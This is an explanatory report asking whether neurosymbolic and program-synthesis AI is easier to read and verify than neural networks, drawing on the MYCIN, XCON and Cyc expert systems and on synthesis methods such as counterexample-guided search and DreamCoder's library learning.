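# Neurosymbolic and program-synthesis AI: would it be easier to understand and verify than neural networks?

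## What these systems are and what it means for one to be legible

Neurosymbolic AI and program synthesis are two overlapping branches of AI research. Researchers in both build systems in which at least part of the knowledge consists of discrete expressions, such as rules, formulas or computer programs, that a machine manipulates by stated operations. A system made entirely of such expressions is a *symbolic system*. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts gradually until the network's outputs fit the data. A *neurosymbolic system* divides the work between a neural network and a symbolic component. *Program synthesis* is the automatic construction of a program that meets a precise statement of what it must do (a *specification*) or that fits a set of examples. Synthesis from examples or observations alone is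 usually called *program induction*.

Symbolic methods dominated AI for several decades. According to *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), they declined because rules handled uncertainty and ambiguity badly, the methods could not process sights and sounds, and planning and theorem-proving by search were hard to scale. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, overtook them. Interest in symbolic methods has returned partly because networks are hard to read and check, and a program might be easier. How much easier depends on what "read" and "check" mean, which a very small task can illustrate.

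### One task, solved twice

Take a list of numbers and find the position of the second-largest. A rule for this fits in five lines:

```
to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:
    top    = the position of the largest number
    rest   = every position except top
    answer = the position in rest that holds the largest number
    return answer
```

Someone who has never programmed can follow the program and predict its answer for a list of any length. A careful reader can also see that it fails on a list with a single number, because `rest` is then empty and the next line has nothing to choose from.

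Here is the same task, for lists of just two numbers, as a table of ten weights:

| Weights into | from the new number | from neuron A | from neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron A | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| neuron B | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| score for first position | none | +1 | −1 |
| score for second position | none | −1 | +1 |

The network takes in the numbers one at a time. Both neurons start at zero. At each step, a neuron multiplies the new number and the two neurons' previous values by its weights, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero. After the last number, the network's answer is the position with the higher score. For the list 3, 5, the first number sets neuron A to 3 and leaves neuron B at 0. After the second number, A becomes 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, while B comes to −5 + 3 − 0 = −2 and resets to 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which is correct.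 Algebra shows that the first score always equals the second number minus the first, and the second score is the negative of that, so the network is always right unless the numbers tie.

These weights are a tidied version of learned ones from *AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, offers as test cases for understanding networks completely. The original weights have the same signs but uneven sizes, and the trained network errs on about one list in 13,000. ARC could derive that error rate from the weights. For lists of three numbers, the network has 32 weights, and the researchers believe they more or less understand it. For lists of ten, it has 432 weights and 16 neurons. The researchers worked out roughly what five of those neurons compute (one holds a running maximum, for instance), but most of the other eleven are densely connected,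 and the same analysis did not work on them.

The five-line rule, meanwhile, is the same for ten numbers as for two. The comparison favours the rule because this task happens to have a short one, whereas nobody has a five-line rule for recognising a cat.

### Three kinds of system

Some systems produce a program or a proof, and no neural network is involved in running the program or checking the proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues reproduce one such program, which controls the accelerator of a simulated race car. It is a single if-then-else. When the car is within a narrow band around the track's axis, the program aims for an engine-speed reading of 0.45, and otherwise for 0.39. In both cases it uses a standard feedback formula from control engineering. It reads two of the car's 29 sensors. The system found this program by searching in a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small programming language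 whose built-in operations suit one kind of task.

In other systems, a neural network passes its output to a symbolic reasoner. A program to detect a cat on top of a table might use one network to find cats, another to find tables, and a few lines of ordinary code to check that both are present and that the cat is above the table. The code is easy to read, but the detectors are as opaque as any other neural network. If one of them mistakes a cushion for a cat, the program can report a cat on the table even though the code is correct.

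A third approach changes how the system learns. DreamCoder, a program-induction system from 2021, starts with a set of problems, including fitting data simulated from physics equations, and a few basic operations on numbers and lists. It searches for programs that solve the problems, looks for fragments that recur across its solutions, and adds those fragments to a library for the next round. By the end it had built its own routines for adding vectors and taking dot products. What it learned is largely in the library as code, though DreamCoder also trains a neural network to guide the search.

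These kinds overlap, since a program that DreamCoder finds also runs without a network. This is because the sorting uses both what the finished product is made of and how the system arrived at it, which Chaudhuri and colleagues treat as separate dimensions of the field.

The outer boundary of the term "neurosymbolic" is also loose. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, denies that a language model is neurosymbolic just because its inputs and outputs are symbols, but accepts the label once something executes the code the model writes. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, likewise includes programming agents that run their code and use the results to revise it. By that usage, much commercial AI is already neurosymbolic, and the label alone doesn't guarantee that a system is readable.

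### Legibility and verifiability

*Legibility* is how well a competent person can predict and explain a system's behaviour after inspecting it with a given amount of effort. *Verifiability* is whether a mechanical check can establish that the system has a stated property. A system can have either one without the other.

A program that labels the behaviour of laboratory mice is legible but not verifiable in the respect that matters most. A search method called NEAR found it from labelled data. As Chaudhuri explains it, the program classifies two mice as sniffing if they are close together or if their accelerations differ only a little. It is right 87% of the time, compared with 89% for a neural network on the same data. A biologist can read the program and disagree with it. But no mechanical check can prove that it detects sniffing, because there is no formal definition of sniffing, only the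 labels in the data. A check could settle narrower questions, such as the range of distances over which the program's output stays the same.

In the opposite case, a network that nobody can read controls a robot, and a short program checks each action the network proposes. The program computes the set of actions that are safe in the current situation. If the proposed action is in the set, the robot takes it, and if not, the program substitutes a safe one. An engineer can prove the whole system safe without examining the network's weights, by showing that it stays safe whatever the network outputs. The proof depends on the code that computes the safe set being correct, and the engineer can't predict from it which of the safe actions the robot will take.

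Some statements about bare networks can also be checked. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra pairs of small networks and asked whether the two networks in each pair agree on every input within a given range. The model had to supply either an input on which they differ or a certificate of agreement that a grading program could check. Such a certificate can be sound even if nobody knows what the two networks are for.

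Legibility depends on the reader and the reader's tools, and those tools changed in late 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 raw weights of a game-playing network, and the model identified the game as Breakout without using software to run calculations. Goedecke (2026) replied in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a good human researcher could do the same. The network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects" and corresponded directly to squares of the game's grid, so three lines of code can turn the first layer into a recognisable picture of the game.

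Results get worse without such labels. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. The model was good at arithmetic and worked out from stored statistics that one network had stopped training after about three updates. But it relied on famous datasets when describing what the networks classified, and it mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photographs. When Ahmed shuffled the order of the output labels on another network, the model still found the correct split between two groups of outputs, but it gave the wrong names to every pair of classes it interpreted. These were mostly single runs on one model, so the results are only suggestive.

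The larger benchmark of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra solved all 448 problems whose answer the weights alone determine. Of its 243 failures, 228 were on problems about how a trained network behaves on real data that the model had not seen. Weights completely determine a network's calculation but not what its inputs represent. A bare program also lacks this correspondence between an internal symbol and a thing in the world, which researchers call *grounding*. The mouse program is readable because someone wrote down that one of its inputs is a distance.

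### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three kinds of transparency.

The strictest sense is *simulatability*, which means that a person can, in reasonable time, work through every calculation the model makes from the inputs to the output. The ten-weight network in the worked example passes this test, but a large enough model of any kind fails it. Lipton concludes that no rule system or decision tree is intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact network. He adds that a decision tree can have an enormous number of branches even though any single case follows a short path through them, so a person might easily trace one decision but be unable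 to understand the whole tree.

*Decomposability* is a weaker requirement. Each part of the model (input, parameter, calculation) must have an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might be labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Large programs usually count as readable in this sense, since no engineer holds a million lines in mind at once. A model isn't decomposable if its inputs are obscure, and even a part that looks clear can mislead. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

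*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge on a single solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. Deep learning has no such guarantee in advance. A system can do well on the other two senses but badly on this one. For example, a simple formula may have been found by a search that is poorly understood.

Lipton argues that legibility matters even when a model scores well on tests, because test scores leave out things people care about. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed treatment, it would have steered care away from the asthma patients, whose risk was lower because of that care. A person who can read the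 model might catch this problem, but the pattern would improve the model's score on a test set drawn from the same hospitals.

### The artefact and its generator

In this report, the *artefact* is the program, proof or rule set that people use. The *generator* is the process that made it, such as a search procedure or a language model.

PROPEL, the method that produced the race-car controller, trains a neural network by trial and error, finds the program in its DSL that best imitates the network's behaviour, and repeats the cycle. The result is the if-then-else program, which an engineer can assess without knowing anything about the network. This advantage covers only that one program. If a language model writes a new program for each job, reading one gives little assurance about the next, so a person or a checker has to inspect each one. The generator's opacity matters even more when a program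 is too long to read closely, because the reader has to trust the generator for the parts they skip.

In the reverse arrangement, a program takes the form of a network. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports on language models that wrote the weights of game-playing networks directly from the rules of unpublished games, and describes the results as "programs in network form". In a set of 21 language-task networks written in a similar way, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The table of ones and minus ones above is the same sort of object. A network can be readable, and much of the difficulty in reading one comes from gradual training on data, which leaves every weight at some arbitrary-looking value.

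### The claim under test

In their 2021 monograph, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote of "potential benefits" and said that neurosymbolic representations are "commonly, easier to interpret and formally verify than neural networks". The claim is stronger in Chaudhuri's later survey, which lists greater reliability, interpretability, verifiability and compositionality as key advantages over end-to-end deep learning.

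Reliability should come from the restrictions of the language. A DSL that contains only sensible building blocks rules out many foolish solutions, and a program with a loop handles inputs of any length by construction. Interpretability should come from being able to read the code step by step, given the meaning of its basic operations. Compositionality means that a module learned for one task can be reused in another, like a library routine. For example, the HOUDINI system learned to detect digits in images and then reused the detector to count them.

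Automatic verification works well on programs that are small, or that split into parts a checker can handle one by one. Chaudhuri points out that neural networks are not small and don't split up this way, and that researchers have so far verified only fairly small ones. Researchers have proved for learned programs that small changes in a controller's input cause only small changes in its output, that outputs stay within bounds, and, in one case, that a policy for the video game Pong wins under reasonable assumptions about its opponent.

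d'Avila Garcez, who would like to see the approach scaled up as an alternative to today's AI, puts the weight on reliability. Numerical errors pile up as a network computes step after step, whereas a chain of logical rules applies exactly at every link. But when the rules come out of a trained network, they describe it only up to their *fidelity*, the degree to which they match what it does, and he calls extracting knowledge from networks the size of large language models "a daunting task, if not impossible".

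According to the surveys, searching through possible programs gets harder very quickly as the programs grow, and finding one with an entirely new structure remains an open problem. People also have to supply a good DSL and the right constraints, which is difficult, and constraints that are too tight hurt performance. Chaudhuri writes that the approach applies in principle, but not yet in practice, to answering complex questions over open-ended text and controlling real-world robots. He adds that researchers still need to evaluate precisely what different specifications contribute to interpretability and safety verification. His main example of interpretability is the mouse program with its plain-English reading, but he presents it without a test of whether people given the program predict outputs any better than people given the network.

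## How large hand-written rule systems fared: MYCIN, XCON and Cyc

The mouse-behaviour program is readable partly because it fits in one sentence. The best evidence on what happens as rules multiply comes from large hand-written systems. MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics, had several hundred if-then rules. XCON, which configured computers, reached about 6,200. Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense, grew to roughly 30 million statements. A person with the right training could read almost any single rule in these systems, so we can use them to test whether a large system is understandable when its individual rules are.

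### Tracing a decision in MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors choose drugs for blood infections and, later, for meningitis. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism, so many of the rules draw on facts about the patient instead. Rule 543 is one of these. In plain English:

```
IF    the infection is meningitis
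AND   there is only indirect evidence about the organism
AND   the meningitis is bacterial
AND   the patient is taking corticosteroids
THEN  suspect E. coli, Klebsiella pneumoniae
      or Pseudomonas aeruginosa
```

Each conclusion carries a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Rule 543 gives 0.4 to *E. coli* and 0.2 to *Klebsiella*. The designers borrowed loosely from probability theory, but these numbers are not probabilities. When two rules support the same conclusion, the second rule's factor is multiplied by the difference between 1 and the first rule's factor, and the result is added to the first. For example, Rule 535 gives 0.2 to *E. coli* if an adult patient with bacterial meningitis is an alcoholic. If that patient also takes steroids, Rule 543 applies too, and the combined figure is 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52.

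MYCIN chose which rules to try by *backward chaining*, which means working back from a question to the evidence. To decide which organisms to treat, it collected every rule with a conclusion about organisms. Each condition in those rules became a new question, which MYCIN answered by applying further rules or asking the doctor.

The doctor could type WHY in reply to any question. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article by a member of the MYCIN team, reproduces a consultation in which the program asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY brought up Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. The second brought up Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. The third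 brought up Rule 543, with a note that its other three conditions already held. The doctor answered no, which ruled out Rule 543. After the consultation, the doctor could ask HOW the program knew that the patient had not received steroids, and trace the conclusion back through Rule 395 to that answer.

These explanations were faithful because MYCIN assembled them from the rules it had used. The developers wanted them because, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. In a later survey, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

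### Good prescriptions

The rules also worked well. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked from hospital records. Five infectious-disease faculty members at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries used to run MYCIN. Together with MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists judged them without knowing who had written which or that a computer was involved.

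| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of specialists (out of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80, far too few to show that it prescribed better. But it clearly performed at the level of the specialists, whose acceptance rate averaged 55.5%. It also used drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the treating doctors never missed an organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

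Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged, and several of the researchers had worked on MYCIN, although the judges had not. The study also tested only the prescriptions, not whether doctors who read the explanations understood the program better or caught its mistakes.

### What the rules left out

Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The team had assumed that rules taken from experts would make sense to learners, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations helped students.

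His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Anyone can read and apply the rule, but it doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule. If a child might die of an infection that only tetracycline will treat, the treatment is worth the risk of discoloured teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule but had no representation of the harm behind it, so it could not weigh that harm against anything else.

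When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, so the omission wasn't carelessness. The intermediate steps stay the same from patient to patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them. A rule that goes directly from symptom to conclusion is also efficient. Clancey considered rewriting the rules as causal chains (how the organism entered the body, where it travelled) and concluded that this would often make diagnosis worse, because many of those steps can't be observed. For example, doctors frequently infer the point of entry from the diagnosis. Rules that work well for diagnosis may therefore be a poor account of the disease.

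Other omissions are harder to spot, because the text of a rule doesn't reveal what each condition is for. Rule 535 requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there to keep the program from asking about drinking when the patient is a child, and has nothing to do with bacteria. Other conditions control the order in which MYCIN takes up questions, so swapping two of them can change the consultation, even though "A and B" means the same as "B and A" in logic. The order of the rules matters too. If MYCIN asks about alcohol before steroids, it is only because someone typed in the alcohol rule first.

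The certainty factors have a similar problem. According to Clancey, the numbers on causal rules generally mix how likely an organism is with how dangerous it would be to overlook it. A reader who sees 0.4 can't tell how much of it reflects likelihood and how much reflects danger.

This matters most to someone who wants to change the system. Clancey's team reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stored the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. The team had to consult the people who had written the original rules for many hours, because nobody had recorded what the rules' conditions were for. The meaning of some terms had also shifted, and "significance" had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. The program still performed correctly, but anyone who wrote a new rule about significance had to know which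 meaning the existing rules relied on.

Clancey later became more modest about how far storing a justification with each rule would fix this. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues had thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By his 1993 *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he regarded justifications as design rationales written after the fact. They don't prove a rule right, but they help later developers see why someone wrote it and how to improve it.

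### XCON and the cost of change

MYCIN's developers could still talk to the people who wrote its rules, but XCON had to keep working for years at a company whose products kept changing. The computer scientist John McDermott wrote XCON, under the name R1, for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers as a list of parts, typically about 90, and many rules limited which parts could go together. XCON worked out a complete arrangement of the parts, which DEC had earlier failed to do with a conventional program.

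It did so by *forward chaining*, the reverse of MYCIN's method. XCON starts from the facts it has and keeps drawing conclusions until the job is finished. OPS5, the language XCON came to use, keeps the facts in a shared store called working memory. The computer finds every rule whose conditions match the store, picks one, carries out its action and looks again. An action usually changes the store, for instance by placing a power supply in a cabinet, so some rules begin to apply and others no longer do. If several rules match, OPS5 prefers those that match the most recent facts, then those with more specific conditions.

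The preference for specific rules makes exceptions easy to add. Suppose a general rule places disk drives in the first free slot, and a developer adds a second rule with the same conditions plus one more, that the drive is a new and hotter model. When both rules match, the computer tries the new one first. Once the new rule has placed the drive somewhere else, the general rule no longer matches. The general rule now applies to fewer drives, although its text hasn't changed, and any other rule that relied on finding the drive in the first slot may stop working. To predict the effect of adding a rule, a developer has to know which existing rules could match in the same situations, which is manageable with fifty rules but much harder with thousands.

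Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, reported that XCON had about 750 rules in 1980 and already judged maintenance to be probably the largest cost. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, reported that by 1987 there were 6,200 rules and about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. The paper called XCON's performance satisfactory but said the program was becoming harder to change. Wright (1993) described the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid as the system's most serious drawback.

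The turnover alone is weak evidence about rules, because DEC kept bringing out new products and any configuration program, including a neural network, would have needed constant updating. The rules had one advantage, since a developer could add a new cabinet by writing it down, without collecting examples and retraining. It is more telling that each change became harder as the collection grew, even though the developers were professionals who worked with the rules all the time and could read every one.

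DEC responded by creating a new rule language called RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit") and starting to write XCON's successor in it. Much as Clancey had with NEOMYCIN, DEC wanted developers to state explicitly the parts of the problem-solving method that XCON's rules had left implicit in their conditions. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while the rewrite was still in progress, so their paper is good evidence of the problem but weaker evidence that RIME solved it.

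XCON was a commercial success. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. A system can evidently stay accurate and profitable long after its developers stop being able to easily predict what an edit will do, as long as the company pays for the upkeep.

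### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 because he thought AI needed common sense and that people would have to write it down. Once Cyc contained enough of this knowledge, he expected it to learn the rest by reading and even by running its own experiments. Cyc's knowledge is written in CycL, a formal language based on logic. For example, `(genls Mouse Rodent)` means that all mice are rodents. Rules with variables let Cyc draw general conclusions, such as that whatever is true of all rodents is true of all mice.

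Nobody can make millions of such statements consistent with one another, so Cyc's designers divided them into *microtheories*, which are collections of statements that share assumptions. Each microtheory has to be internally consistent, but two microtheories may contradict each other. For example, one about the novel *Dracula* can include vampires, while one about biology rules them out. A specialised microtheory can inherit statements from more general ones, so editing a general one can change conclusions in many places.

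A single line of CycL can have millions of consequences. If Cyc's knowledge base contains 10,000 groups of animals and plants, it would take about a hundred million statements of the form "no mouse is a moose" to record which groups don't overlap. One rule can replace them all by stating that two groups have no members in common if neither is known to contain the other. The rule is short and clear, but its effects depend on what is missing from the rest of the knowledge base. If nobody had entered the fact that mice are rodents, Cyc would infer that no mouse is a rodent, and a reader couldn't discover that error by studying the rule.

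Finding a chain of logic through so many statements is slow. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Cyc's designers dealt with it by separating the system's knowledge, which stays in CycL, from its reasoning. Over a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each with its own data structures and methods, handle the kinds of subproblem they can solve quickly. As a result, even someone who knows every relevant statement can't easily tell whether Cyc will find a particular answer in a reasonable time.

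In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that a trustworthy AI should be able to show the reasoning behind any answer so that a person can audit it. They offered Cyc as a system built to do this, unlike language models. Businesses had already tried to sell this feature. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor would type a request in ordinary English, and the system was supposed to return suitable patients along with the steps of reasoning behind each choice.

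Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which Tsai (2025) excerpts in *Obituary for Cyc*, is much harsher, concluding that Cyc failed after about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat repeatedly predicted that a breakthrough was close, but Cyc never reached the stage at which it would learn for itself. Around 2015, the company behind Cyc turned to commercial work and removed most of the public information about the system.

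The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Liu mainly argues that Cyc never became generally intelligent, but it could still have given a clear trace for each answer it did produce. Lenat and Marcus argue from Cyc's design and don't show that people who read its traces catch more errors. An audit of one answer also covers only the statements that the answer used. Reading all 30 million assertions once, at ten seconds each, would take one person about forty years of full-time work. More than thirty researchers still want to build a broad store of knowledge of the kind that Cyc was meant to be (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025, *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*).

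### From written rules to learned ones

People could still trace a single inference in MYCIN and, by its builders' account, in Cyc, because each answer uses only a few of the rules. Lipton made the same observation about large decision trees. Predicting the effect of a change became harder as the systems grew, because a new rule can interact with any of the others. The evidence for this comes from maintainers' reports rather than controlled experiments, but Clancey's team and DEC's engineers found the same problem independently, in different fields and in systems that chained in opposite directions.

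Rules that a computer learns would present the same difficulty. If a learning algorithm produced 6,200 rules in OPS5, they would compete for the same facts as DEC's did. Learned rules would also have no authors to consult, and human authors made NEOMYCIN possible. That loss may matter less than it seems, because the doctors often could not justify their own rules. Their shortcuts came from years of practice, somewhat as a program's rules come from data. Learned rules might also lack meaningful names, since a person chose every name in MYCIN and a search procedure can work without them.

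In other ways, learned programs should do better. Much of XCON's cost came from editing by hand, whereas a learning system could run again on new examples. The new version may differ from the old one throughout, though, so a reader who understood the old program would have to start again. A search can also favour short programs, which DEC's engineers had little chance to do while adding rules for each new product. OPS5 is also an unusually hard case, because any rule can affect any other through the shared memory. In a language with separate functions, a programmer can often tell from the code which parts an edit could affect. The history of hand-written rules therefore counts most against large, flat collections of learned rules. It gives little reason to doubt that people could understand something like the race-car controller, which has a single if-then-else and no other rules that a change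 could affect.

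## How a program is found from examples

A learned program has no human author who can explain it, so its readability depends largely on the language the computer searches in and how the computer chooses among the programs that fit the examples.

### Searching a small language

The simplest method is to try every program. Suppose a DSL has 20 operations on lists, such as sorting or reversing, and a program is a sequence in which each operation acts on the result of the one before. There are 20 programs of length one, 400 of length two and 20^5 = 3.2 million of length five. A computer that tests a million programs a second can test all the programs of length five in about three seconds. It would take four months to test the roughly 10^13 programs of length ten, and about a million years to test those of length fifteen.

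One remedy is to allow fewer programs. *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (Fitzgerald, 2020) describes a method that builds programs from a fixed set of operations, using each exactly once. With one operation that takes a single input and another that takes two, only six programs are possible for a given starting value. This makes the search much easier, but the method cannot find a program that needs the same operation twice unless someone supplies a second copy of that operation.

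Another remedy is to rule out many programs at once. *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani, 2024) illustrates this with the mouse-labelling task. Its partly finished program labels a video frame "sniffing" if the distance between two mice is at or below a threshold, which the search has to fill in. A person has labelled two training frames, one "not sniffing", with the mice 101 units apart, and the other "sniffing", with the mice 65 units apart.

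The method tests a whole range of thresholds at once. Any threshold from 0 to 50 labels both frames "not sniffing", so the accuracy is exactly one half. Thresholds from 50 to 100 give an accuracy between one half and one, which is more promising, so the search splits that range in two. Every threshold from 75 to 100 gets both frames right. No program can do better, so the search stops without examining the other ranges further.

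The result is provably optimal, but only on these two frames. Any threshold from 65 to just under 101 would have scored equally well. A biologist who reads "distance ≤ 75" in the finished program might mistake 75 for a finding about mice, but it is only the point where the search happened to split the range.

### Learning from wrong guesses

For some tasks, people can specify exactly what the program must do on every input. In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, a solver first finds a program that meets this specification on a handful of inputs. A checker then searches all possible inputs for one on which the program violates it. If the checker finds one, the solver adds that input to the handful and tries again.

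Fitzgerald's running example is a puzzle about binary numbers. Given a number, the program must output a 1 in the position of its rightmost 0, and 0s everywhere else. For example, 1011 becomes 0100. The available operations are `not`, which flips every bit, `and`, which keeps a 1 only where both of its inputs have one, and adding 1. If each operation may appear at most once, a run on four-bit numbers might go like this:

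| Round | Inputs the solver has seen | Program it proposes | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | x + 1 | Wrong on 0010: gives 0011, should be 0001 |
| 2 | 0000, 0010 | (x and not x) + 1 | Wrong on 0001: gives 0001, should be 0010 |
| 3 | 0000, 0010, 0001 | (not x) and (x + 1) | No failing input |

The second proposal outputs 0001 whatever the input, because a number and its bitwise complement have no 1s in common. That happens to be the right answer for both inputs seen so far, but the next counterexample eliminates the program.

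Three inputs were enough to find a program that is correct on all sixteen. A 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, too many to try, so the checker is usually an *SMT solver*, a tool that decides whether a logical formula about numbers or bits can be true. It treats the input as an unknown and either finds a value that makes the program fail or proves that none exists. Fitzgerald's synthesiser solves the puzzle in under a second and finds the shortest solution in about a minute. It still hadn't solved some harder benchmark problems when Fitzgerald stopped waiting.

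The finished program comes with a proof that it is correct, but most people would need an explanation of why it works, even though each of its three operations is simple. Adding 1 turns any 1s at the right-hand end into 0s, turns the rightmost 0 into a 1, and leaves the bits further left unchanged. In `not x`, those unchanged bits are all reversed, so `and` sets them to 0 and leaves only the new 1.

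The proof also depends on having a specification, which the sniffing task lacks. Many programs will fit any small set of labels, so the search needs some other way to choose among them.

### When a rule beats a lookup table

One program that always fits the examples is a table that lists them. It is useless for any new input. To avoid such solutions, many systems look for the program with the smallest total description length, measured in bits:

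L(program) + L(data given program)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write the program down. The second is the number of bits needed to correct whatever the program gets wrong about the data.

Suppose there are ten examples, including 2 → 7 and 5 → 16, and the hidden rule is to multiply by three and add one. If each number in the data takes 8 bits, a lookup table needs 16 bits per example, or 160 in total. If the DSL has 32 symbols, each symbol takes 5 bits, so the five-symbol rule `add(multiply(x, 3), 1)` takes 25 bits. Both programs reproduce the data perfectly, so the second term is zero for both, and the rule's total is 135 bits smaller.

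Now suppose someone recorded one of the outputs wrongly. The rule needs a correction, with 4 bits to say which of the ten examples it concerns and 8 bits for the recorded value. Its total rises to 37 bits. The table still costs 160, and it has stored the mistake as though it were a fact. (Both programs also need a few bits to say how many corrections follow, but this cost is the same for each.)

With only one example, the table takes 16 bits and is shorter than the rule, which is reasonable because one example is little evidence of a pattern. With two, the table takes 32 bits and the rule still takes 25, so the rule is shorter. But if the DSL had no multiplication, the shortest way to write the rule would be `add(add(add(x, x), x), 1)`, which has seven symbols and takes 35 bits, so the table would be shorter for the same two examples. The choice of operations therefore affects which program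 counts as simplest, and so which one the search returns.

There is an equivalent way to put this in terms of probability. As Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, explain, the language sets the odds before the search has seen any data, and shorter programs start with higher odds. If each extra bit halves a program's starting probability, the program with the smallest total length is also the most probable one given the data. (The universal prior applies this weighting to every program that a general-purpose computer can run.)

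### Building a library

DreamCoder applies the same accounting to the language itself. A six-symbol fragment that occurs in ten programs takes up 60 symbols. If it is stored once in a library and called ten times, it takes up 6 + 10 = 16. DreamCoder adds a routine to the library when doing so reduces the combined length of the library and all the programs rewritten to use it.

Recurring fragments can be hard to see. One of DreamCoder's early programs doubled every number in a list, and another subtracted one from every number. Both were loops in a very basic language, but they were written differently. To find what they share, DreamCoder searches through other ways of writing each program that give the same results. There were about 10^14 of them in this case, but DreamCoder can represent them compactly enough to search in minutes. The shared part was `map`, the standard operation that applies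 a function to every item in a list.

Routines can then build on one another. In an experiment on lists, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, then used that to find the nth largest. Its program for sorting a list finds the largest number, then the second-largest, and so on. The program makes five calls to the library, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. Written in the original language, it makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

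The library shortens the search because programs need far fewer steps, even though each step offers more choices. In the simplified count from earlier, 20 operations give about 4 × 10^41 sequences of length 32. If the library doubles the number of operations to 40, there are only about 100 million sequences of length five. DreamCoder's neural network shortens the search further by predicting which operations a problem is likely to need, so the search tries the most likely programs first. DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before any learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem.

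Because the two sorting programs do the same thing, comparing them is a good way to test how vocabulary affects legibility. Ellis and colleagues say the short version reads naturally and call the long one "cryptic", but the short one reads naturally only to someone who knows what its five calls do, and the nth-largest routine sits four layers deep in the library. DreamCoder doesn't name its routines. It writes them in lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions, and a person has to work out that one of them means "nth largest".

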